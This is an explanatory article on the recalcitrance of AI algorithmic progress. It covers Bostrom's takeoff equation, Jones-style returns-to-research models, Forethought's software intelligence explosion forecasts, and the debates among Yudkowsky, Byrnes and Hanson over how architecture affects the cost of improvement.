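# Recalcitrance of algorithmic progress in AI: how hard AI algorithms are to improve, and how system architecture affects the cost

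## What recalcitrance means and how algorithmic progress is measured

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in an argument about what happens after researchers build an AI with roughly human-level general ability. A modest amount of further work could take such a system far past human level if its recalcitrance is low, but would improve it only a little if its recalcitrance is high. Bostrom called the transition from human level to far beyond it the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

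Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They expect AI to take over most AI research and development within a few years. Whether progress then speeds up depends heavily on how hard AI algorithms are to improve and how fast that difficulty grows as researchers use up the easy improvements.

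### Bostrom's equation

Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* contains a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, or more plainly research effort, is the design effort that people or AI put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort. The rate of improvement doubles if the effort doubles or the recalcitrance halves.

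*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, correctly notes that the equation is true by definition, since recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by the rate of improvement. How effort and recalcitrance change over time is open to dispute. Bostrom expected effort to rise around human level, first because a promising system attracts money and staff, and later because the system itself does more of the work. He thought recalcitrance could move either way. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, which raises it, but some improvements make later ones easier. He compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain.

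Bostrom named three things that a developer can improve.

- **Algorithms.** These are the procedures by which a system learns and reasons, including its architecture, or basic design. He found their recalcitrance difficult to predict, partly because he thought it might differ greatly from one architecture to another.
- **Content.** This covers what the system knows: stored facts, skills and records of experience. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at enormous speed. It could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks and gain a great deal without any change to its algorithms.
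- **Hardware.** More computers can run more copies of the system, and faster computers can run each copy faster. In the short term, twice the money buys roughly twice the machines.

A system can therefore be easy to improve overall even if its algorithms are very hard to improve. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that content and hardware would add much in practice, since a developer would normally have exploited both on the way to human level. They have a good case on content, because developers train today's language models on internet text from the start and so have already used most of the unread text that Bostrom pictured.

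The equation has no units. Bostrom acknowledged this and called the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody specified how to quantify intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. One commenter in the reading group compared computers of different power. A machine with twice the speed can extract twice as many square roots in an hour, but it may extend a weather forecast by only a fixed number of days. It could therefore be counted as twice as intelligent or as more intelligent by a constant amount, and that choice affects whether recalcitrance appears to rise or fall.

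### The efficiency gain

Most later work measures compute instead of intelligence. Developers count the compute used to train a model in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If a new method reaches the same performance with less compute, its efficiency gain is the factor by which compute falls.

Suppose that a model built with last year's methods needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score on a test, and that this year's methods need only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency gain is a factor of 4. A developer can reach the same score with less compute, or use the full 10^24 FLOP to get a better model. That better model performs as well as one built with last year's methods and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure is the model's effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If the developer also triples actual compute, effective compute rises twelvefold.

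Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this definition in its Gradient Updates newsletter but warns that the usual label, "algorithmic progress", may be a misnomer. Better training data also lowers the compute needed for a given score, so the efficiency gain reflects improvements in both data and algorithms. "Software progress" is more accurate. It leaves out hardware but combines what Bostrom calls algorithms and content, so a large efficiency gain does not by itself show that algorithms were easy to improve.

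*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes two ways to infer the efficiency of a whole field, which can't be measured directly. Researchers can fix a benchmark and a passing score, then record how the compute needed to reach that score falls over time. They can also fit a statistical model to many AI systems and extract a single averaged efficiency figure. Erdil and colleagues consider neither method fully satisfactory, because progress has more than one dimension. The compute needed to reach a given score may fall sharply on a narrow benchmark but barely change on a broad one.

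Measured efficiency also depends on the size of the training run, because some methods save more compute on large runs than on small ones, perhaps a factor of 4 at 10^22 FLOP and 10 at 10^24. A single efficiency figure rests on the assumption that the factor is the same at every scale. When it isn't, measured efficiency can rise just because developers use more compute, without any new idea.

Effective compute also fails as a measure for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks extremely efficient if the compute used to train the larger model is left out. Distillation lowers the price of existing abilities, but as Epoch AI points out, it does not let a developer with a fixed maximum budget reach abilities beyond those of the larger model.

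### What the next improvement costs

With efficiency as the unit, researchers can write down how much effort each further gain requires. They usually borrow a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, for example 50% a year. The symbols have these meanings:

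- A is the level of efficiency, relative to some starting date.
- t is time.
- I is the research input, meaning the effort applied at a given moment. (It does not stand for intelligence.)
- θ is a constant that sets the general productivity of research.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. If β is zero, every doubling of efficiency takes the same work. If β is positive, each doubling takes more than the last.
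- λ measures how well research scales with the number of people or machines working at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the exponent β to represent "fishing out", because the easier discoveries are made first, and the exponent λ to represent "stepping on toes", because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

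The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues show that when effort and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, r is about 1.5. An equivalent description is often easier to hold in mind: r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With r at 2, doubling all the work ever done on AI software would quadruple its efficiency. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point, but the values are otherwise not comparable.)

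As long as the researchers are human and β is positive, steady progress requires a growing workforce. If the workforce stays the same size, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even if r is above 1.

### When AI does the research

The situation changes once AI supplies the effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the simplest case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research work. Research input is then I = cA, where c is the stock of compute. Substituting this into Jones's formula gives:

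(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A increases. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises. If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential.

Suppose, for simplicity, that λ is 1. Under Jones's formula, the effort needed to double efficiency from level A is then proportional to A^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before. If the AI workforce has also doubled in the meantime, the time required changes by a factor of 2^β/2.

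| Returns to research (r) | β | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last, if the AI workforce doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r at 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. With r at 1, every doubling takes six months. With r at 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months. In all three cases, each doubling requires more research than the last, so doublings get faster only if the workforce grows faster than the amount of research required.

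Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same point with a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continued forever, this second series sums to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model is infinite. In Jones's formula, r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

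No real system will become infinitely efficient. Ord takes the infinity to mean that some factor missing from the model must take over before that date. Chan and colleagues likewise say that acceleration lasts only while r stays above 1. Published estimates of r for AI software are both above and below 1.

The derivation also rests on assumptions that may be false, most obviously that research effort consists only of thinking. AI researchers also run experiments, and Epoch AI cautions that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if the compute those experiments need does not fall along with everything else.

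Another limitation is that many of the available measurements cover the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can support depends on the efficiency of running one. The two may improve at similar rates, but an estimate of r from training data is not exactly the r that the threshold requires.

Better software can make AI researchers more capable as well as more efficient, which further complicates measurement. Forethought counts an improvement in capability as a "doubling" if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This convention is reasonable but very hard to apply to real systems. Ord observes that a model limited to efficiency describes an explosion of labour, with no gain in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always choose to work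 on intelligence instead.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both effects in the formula. It no longer assumes that research capacity rises in step with technology, and has capacity grow at the slower of two rates: the rate at which effective compute grows, and the rate at which the remaining human-only tasks shrink and stop holding research back. r must still exceed 1, but the slower process now determines r. Large efficiency gains alone would not be enough if people still had to do an essential part of the work.

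### Rising costs and falling recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation and Jones's formula fit together once intelligence has a unit. Let efficiency A stand in for intelligence, let I be the optimization power, and keep λ at 1. Multiplying both sides of Jones's formula by A gives the absolute rate of improvement:

dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I

Bostrom's equation for the same quantity is dA/dt = I / recalcitrance, so recalcitrance must equal A^(β−1)/θ. When r is 1, β is also 1 and recalcitrance is constant. When r is above 1, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and when r is below 1, it rises. This is consistent with the mathematics in Bostrom's book, where constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth if the AI does all the work on itself.

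This result often confuses people because each doubling of efficiency can take more research than the last while recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense falls. Suppose r = 2 and raising efficiency from 1 to 2 takes 100 researcher-years. Going from 2 to 4 then takes 141, and going from 4 to 8 takes 200, so improvement gets harder per doubling. But the step from 2 to 4 adds two units of efficiency at about 71 researcher-years each, and the step from 4 to 8 adds four units at 50 each, so improvement gets easier per unit.

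Two people could look at the same record and reasonably disagree about whether AI is becoming more recalcitrant, because the answer depends on how they measure intelligence. This is the same problem as the reading-group commenter's puzzle about square roots and weather forecasts. If intelligence rises in proportion to efficiency, recalcitrance falls whenever r is above 1. If each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance is the effort per doubling, and it rises whenever β is positive. Efficiency follows the same course over time under both measures, so r is more useful to argue about than recalcitrance.

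The conversion also shows how favourable Bostrom's best-known illustration was. He supposed that a constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and that the AI's own contribution then grows to match everyone else's. From that moment, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability becomes infinite on paper after 18 months. Since constant effort produces regular doublings, every doubling takes the same effort, so β is zero. Bostrom offered the scenario only as an example of what the equation allows, but it leaves out any rise in the effort needed per doubling, which even the r = 2 row of the table includes.

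## The view that a system's design sets the cost, which could fall suddenly

Jones's formula treats progress as a smooth curve, with each doubling of efficiency taking a fixed multiple of the effort the last one took. Bostrom doubted that AI had to follow such a curve. He argued that recalcitrance depends on a system's architecture, so the effort needed to bring one kind of AI to human level is a poor guide to the effort needed to improve it further, or to improve another kind. Getting from human level to far beyond it might be easier than reaching human level.

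One of his examples was whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*, progress before the first working copy depends on scanning and image interpretation, which need a lot of physical equipment. After that, developers can improve the copy by editing software. Bostrom therefore expected recalcitrance to drop just after human level and rise again once developers had made the easy edits. He put human organisations near the high end of recalcitrance. People spend enormous effort improving them, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year.

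### Bostrom's three routes

For AI algorithms, Bostrom described three situations in which improvement could turn out to be easier than the record suggests.

The simplest way for progress to become easier suddenly is for someone to find a missing insight. Suppose a project has solved most of the problems in building a general AI but lacks one key idea. Its system performs poorly however much work the staff put into everything else. When somebody supplies the idea, all the earlier work takes effect at once, and the system could go from below human level to well above it with no pause in between.

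Bostrom also imagined an AI with two subsystems. One uses specialised techniques for particular problems, and the other uses general reasoning. The AI uses whichever answer is better. Suppose the specialised subsystem always scores 100, while the general one starts at 25 and doubles with each unit of research effort.

| Units of effort so far | Specialised part | General part | Whole system | Gain from the last unit |
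|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 200 |

Recalcitrance measured on the whole system is infinite for the first two units of effort, because they produce no gain. It then falls to 0.01 units of effort per point, and then to 0.005. Yet the general part doubled every time, and nothing about the research changed between the second unit and the third. Anyone who had tested the general part separately would have expected the jump.

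The example is less informative about how fast progress will be after the jump, because hidden progress can make a takeoff surprising even if it isn't fast. Suppose instead that each doubling of the general part takes twice as much effort as the one before. The general part then needs 1 unit of effort to reach 50, 2 more to reach 100, 4 more to reach 200 and 8 more to reach 400. The whole system still stays at 100 for a while and then starts to climb, but going from 200 to 400 takes more effort than all the earlier progress combined.

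In the remaining situation, observers misjudge AI's progress. They tend to measure intelligence on a human scale, and an AI below the bottom of that scale just looks stupid, even if it is improving quickly. Yudkowsky (2013) makes the same point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. On a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, AI seemed to him to be stuck below the bottom, but on one from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans, it was moving steadily. The whole range of human ability takes up only a short stretch of this longer scale, so an AI that improves at a constant pace might cross that stretch quickly.

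### Evidence from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted evidence on whether intelligence gets harder to improve near the human level. Natural selection is the only process known to have crossed that range, so he looked at the evolution of the human brain.

If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed as brains got better. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this. Roughly 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Brain size grew linearly or somewhat faster over the period. He admitted the comparison is crude. It assumes that the later interval produced as much cognitive improvement as the earlier one, and selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could have hidden an increase in the difficulty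 of finding improvements.

He answers the problem of stronger selection with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one that raises it by 0.3% has a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk much as brains improved, evolution would have nearly stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that there is little room for strongly diminishing returns, though he allowed that sexual selection might have rewarded small differences in intelligence out of proportion to their usefulness.

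His second piece of evidence is brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. A more efficient neural design could have let our ancestors do the same thinking with smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so better design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This suggests that a better AI algorithm can raise the returns on hardware as well as reduce the need for it.

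Yudkowsky then argued that engineers can plan ahead and natural selection cannot, so he expected them to get past most places where evolution would stall. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because humans and chimpanzees share the great majority of their neural architecture. He thought that engineers who could build the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest of an early human brain would have little work left to do.

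He combined this with the idea that an AI can work on itself, and predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough". An AI too weak to make useful improvements would stall unless people helped it. A strong enough AI would improve itself, get better at doing so and accelerate. He expected the range between these outcomes to be narrow. Today's systems seem to fall within it, since they write most of their developers' code but still work under human direction. This is consistent with his prediction, because he thought any system in that range would be moving towards acceleration, but AI no longer resembles the stalled systems he had in mind in 2013.

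The evolutionary argument has a more serious weakness, which Yudkowsky identified in a footnote. If the eighty-and-ninety-year scenario did happen, he wrote, he would suppose that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain. Language models come close to this, since they learn from text written by modern humans and don't resemble an early human at any stage. The smooth path from apes to humans is therefore weak evidence about how hard language models are to improve, though it is better evidence about an AI that works the way a brain does.

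### The case for a brain-like design

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, says he believes language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks they are the wrong kind of algorithm and expects a different design to get there with startlingly little effort.

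Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million broadly similar units. He regards it as one general learning algorithm that begins life almost blank. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, let humans invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks developers of language models make up for its absence with vast amounts of compute and engineering.

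He thinks that once a brain-like AI does anything that looks impressive, it will need between zero and 30 person-years of further research (at most, fifteen people working for two years) to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario based on language models, which by his reading allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch.

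Byrnes observes that most people who expect a fast takeoff think recalcitrance is high and rising but research effort will rise even faster. He thinks recalcitrance will be low all the way from the first impressive results to superintelligence, so progress would be sudden even if research effort stayed the same. He estimates that this transition will take two years or less, and expects self-improving AI to shorten it only a little, because most of it would already be over.

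This depends on most of the difficulty coming early, before the system impresses anyone. Byrnes defends that assumption by comparing two ways of learning. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful quickly but have trouble going beyond what people already know. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to resemble AlphaZero. Because it could not become competent by imitating people, its learning algorithm would have to be nearly complete before it could do useful work that language models can't. Developers could then make it bigger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn.

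The cortex is good evidence that a powerful and compact learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the last part of the research will be short. AlphaZero had exact rules and a clear result in every game, and could play as many games as its developers could pay for. Science and business don't offer such convenient conditions for learning. Byrnes does not present the 30 person-years as a measurement, and a reader could accept all his claims about the cortex and still expect thousands of person-years of work after the first impressive results.

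### Why connected parts slow improvement

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) present a model that gives a general account of why one design should be easier to improve than another, which neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes provides. They wanted to explain why the cost of products such as solar cells and transistors tends to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They did not make the model for AI, but its main variable is the structure of the design, which is also the variable at issue here.

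The model represents a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. A change to one component also affects others that depend on it. In the basic version, every component affects d components, counting itself. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
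4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before. Otherwise, discard them.

Improvement slows down even when the components are independent (d = 1), because a random new design rarely beats a good one. Suppose new costs fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Once a component's cost is down to 0.1, only one try in ten lowers it further. Now suppose d is 4 and each of the four affected components costs 0.1. A try succeeds only if the four new costs add up to less than 0.4, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

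McNerney and colleagues show that in the long run the total cost c falls as a power of the number of attempts t:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. It equals 1 in the example above and is higher if cheap versions are rare. The number of components does not appear in the exponent, so a technology with many components can improve as fast in the long run as one with few, provided the components depend on one another to the same degree. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost to about 80% of its previous level, a common figure in studies of real industries.

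The result translates easily into the terms used for AI. If cost stands for the compute needed to reach a given performance, then efficiency is its inverse, and 1/(γd) is the returns to research, r. (In Jones's formula, this corresponds to β = γd and λ = 1.) With γ at 1, the model gives these values:

| Components affected by each change (d) | Returns to research (r) | Growth in total attempts needed to double efficiency |
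|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16 times |

Progress therefore takes far more attempts when a system's components depend on each other. A tenfold gain in efficiency takes ten times as many attempts if the components are independent, but 10,000 times as many if each change affects four of them. A redesign that lowered d from four to two would double r, so later improvements would take fewer attempts. This is a concrete version of Bostrom's claim that architectures can differ greatly in recalcitrance.

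It also shows that simplifying the connections in a redesign would not be enough to produce acceleration if the components themselves were hard to improve. Since d cannot be less than 1, r exceeds 1 only if γ is below 1, which means that good versions of individual components have to be fairly easy to find.

In real technologies, some components have more connections than others, and the slowest to improve determine how fast the total cost falls. The other components get cheaper until one or two slow ones account for most of the cost. The total then barely changes for long periods and drops sharply when someone improves the bottleneck. From outside, this would look a lot like Bostrom's missing insight. But large drops become rarer as the technology matures, so the model doesn't support the idea that breakthroughs would come faster and faster.

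McNerney and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that matter greatly for AI. The inventors in their model try things at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, whereas real researchers use theory and experience and should do better. The pattern of connections also stays fixed. The model predicts that the pace of improvement will change if the pattern does, but it does not cover how people find a better pattern. The values of r in the table are therefore not estimates for AI, and the model leaves out the effort needed to find a new architecture, on which Bostrom and Byrnes both rely.

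### Is the fall in recalcitrance real?

Katja Grace, who led the reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that his three situations support his argument. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, she pointed out that two of them, the pair of subsystems and the human-centred scale, explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to think that recalcitrance will be low.

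The numerical example supports her point, since it assumes that the general part was easy to improve from the beginning. The mistake could still have serious consequences, because companies and governments plan around the performance they can see and might have very little warning. But this is an argument for better measurement, and it doesn't show how hard AI is to improve.

Grace accepted that a missing insight could arrive after everything else was in place, but thought this rarely happens on a large scale. She also saw nothing in the argument specific to intelligence, since someone could say the same about any unfinished project.

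Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. He offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Most of these are poor comparisons to AI, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them. His argument that intelligence is a special case is much better. The claim that a key idea is missing is pure speculation for most projects, but AI has a working example in the brain, which learns in a way that nobody yet understands. An important idea about learning algorithms therefore remains undiscovered, though it may not be the only thing missing.

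A participant in the reading group offered a different defense of Bostrom, arguing that computers already have some advantages over people, such as reading speed, so an AI that lacks only the quality of human thought will be superhuman as soon as it has that too. Critics of a sudden takeoff, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, reply that developers would already have used up the gains from speed, scale and copying on the way to human level. Other commenters made a similar argument about content and hardware.

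Byrnes responds that something must still be holding the system back at that point. He argues that anyone who expects gradual progress should be able to name an ingredient that improves slowly and that lets an AI do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. The challenge is fair, but failing to meet it is only weak evidence against gradual progress, because difficult projects regularly run into obstacles that nobody listed in advance, and a project to build an unfamiliar kind of AI seems especially likely to.

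### Small innovations and shared content

The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in a long 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which appears in a volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Hanson holds that technologies advance mainly through many small innovations, and that a system's capability comes more from its accumulated knowledge and skills than from a few deep design principles. If so, no single change of architecture would make recalcitrance fall sharply, and no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

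In the future that Yudkowsky says this view implies, successful AI designs become similar enough that knowledge and improvements can pass between them. Developers earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves, so laggards catch up cheaply, much as China has grown faster than Australia by importing existing technology. Yudkowsky himself expected something closer to the history of humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees could not borrow the genetic improvements of early humans, and they kept falling further behind. AI projects in 2013 used such different designs that they could hardly share improvements either.

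Events have supported Hanson on this point. In 2013 Yudkowsky acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, and said this had moved him towards Hanson's position. Since then, the leading AI developers have all adopted variants of the transformer, so a good idea from one company can often work at another. Yudkowsky's fallback argument was that if a discovery brought large enough gains, one project would get far ahead before anyone could copy it. This may be true, but it assumes the large gains that Hanson disputes.

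Hanson's emphasis on content could also undermine the evolutionary argument. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees partly because there are many more of us and because language lets us build on one another's knowledge. Perhaps the brain's design improved only modestly, just enough to make language possible, and culture produced the remaining gains. That would be a one-time gain, with no reason to expect another like it above the human level. Yudkowsky replies that culture cannot explain the whole difference, since chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing skills would probably still never understand linear algebra. He adds that humans may have barely begun to benefit from sharing knowledge. People have to teach each other slowly through words, while AIs might copy complete skills directly. He admits that historical growth records can hardly settle whether the big gains are all in the past.

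Nobody in this debate denies that small innovations matter. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a 1998 post to a futurist mailing list, argues that large insights matter too and takes examples from AI. One is the neural network, which captures a pattern in many small trainable elements so that nobody has to program it explicitly. That idea underlies all of today's leading systems. But it became useful only after decades of smaller improvements, faster chips and more data, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

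In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). He concludes that switching language models from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer made a huge difference, while all later improvements to the core learning algorithm add up to perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. He takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the best a given design can do fairly quickly. If so, a new design could reach its full strength soon after its discovery.

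This account is evidence against Hanson's prediction about small innovations but supports his prediction about content, because Byrnes credits much of the remaining progress to better training data. Byrnes answers that brain-like AI would not depend on such data, and would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas much faster than today. He does not regard the comparison with language models as strong evidence for either side, and he is right to be cautious, since he expects brain-like AI to work quite differently from language models.

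His forecast also assumed that people would discover the new design, using language models as ordinary productivity tools. If AI systems become capable researchers, they may find better architectures themselves, and the effort the search takes would then depend on how much research AI can do.

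## The view that automated researchers will outpace rising costs

In a March 2025 report from Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, research effort could grow faster than the difficulty of improving AI software. The result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, even without more chips. Eth and Davidson accept that each improvement is harder to find than the last, and their argument doesn't need a missing insight or a new design to make improvements easier to find.

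### Where the extra effort comes from

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so after training, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that developers could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of the models of early 2025 this way, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

The first automated researchers might still be expensive to run. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to make these AIs cheaper to run soon afterwards.

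They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation could cut this to a month or two. Whether progress then speeds up further depends on r, the returns to research. They give two examples in which the first doubling takes a month:

| Returns to research (r) | Length of successive doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

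Progress slows in the first example, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a dramatic first year if the initial speed-up is large enough.

Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely".

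### How the forecast works

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the speed and size of such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI takes over all AI research, and it holds the stock of chips fixed from then on. It splits the research input in Jones's formula into two parts:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) (L^α C^(1−α))^λ

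L is cognitive labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. Because AI now supplies the labour, L rises in proportion to the level of software, A, while C stays the same. The returns to research become r = λα/β, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. This assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. That assumption is disputed, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as a necessary condition for an intelligence explosion.

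The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the time this doubling took. The first one takes three months divided by the initial speed-up from automation.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, which is set so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

Here, the level of software includes capability as well as efficiency. The three-month starting figure is partly a guess. Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to account for improvements that developers make after the main training run, and then to three because a more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one.

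The user of the model has to supply four numbers. Davidson and Houlden chose these:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Guess, from small surveys and simple models |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | One measurement, followed by five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Guess |
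| Gain from parallel researchers (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumption |

**Initial speed-up.** Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers imply that software progress would become about 10 times as fast. The researchers' answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply 28 times. Interviews for *AI 2027* about how much researchers would slow down with less compute imply 21 times. The formula in Davidson and Houlden's model gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8-fold and thinking 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5-fold.

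Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have already made some of the easy improvements. The choice is cautious, but all the estimates behind it are opinions or consequences of other assumptions, and nobody has observed a research field receiving 900 times as much labour.

**Returns to research.** Here they start from data, Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition software, and then adjust it step by step.

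| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (training efficiency in image recognition) | 1.4 | Estimate from data |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 | Judgement, from small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
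| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 | Extrapolation from the guessed distance to the limits |

The final value is close to the measured one only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the two upward adjustments, the next two adjustments would bring r down to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. If the three downward adjustments were left out instead, r would be 4. The measurement is therefore weak evidence about whether r is above 1, and the model's wide range reflects this. In the model, r has about a 60% chance of being above 1 at the moment of full automation.

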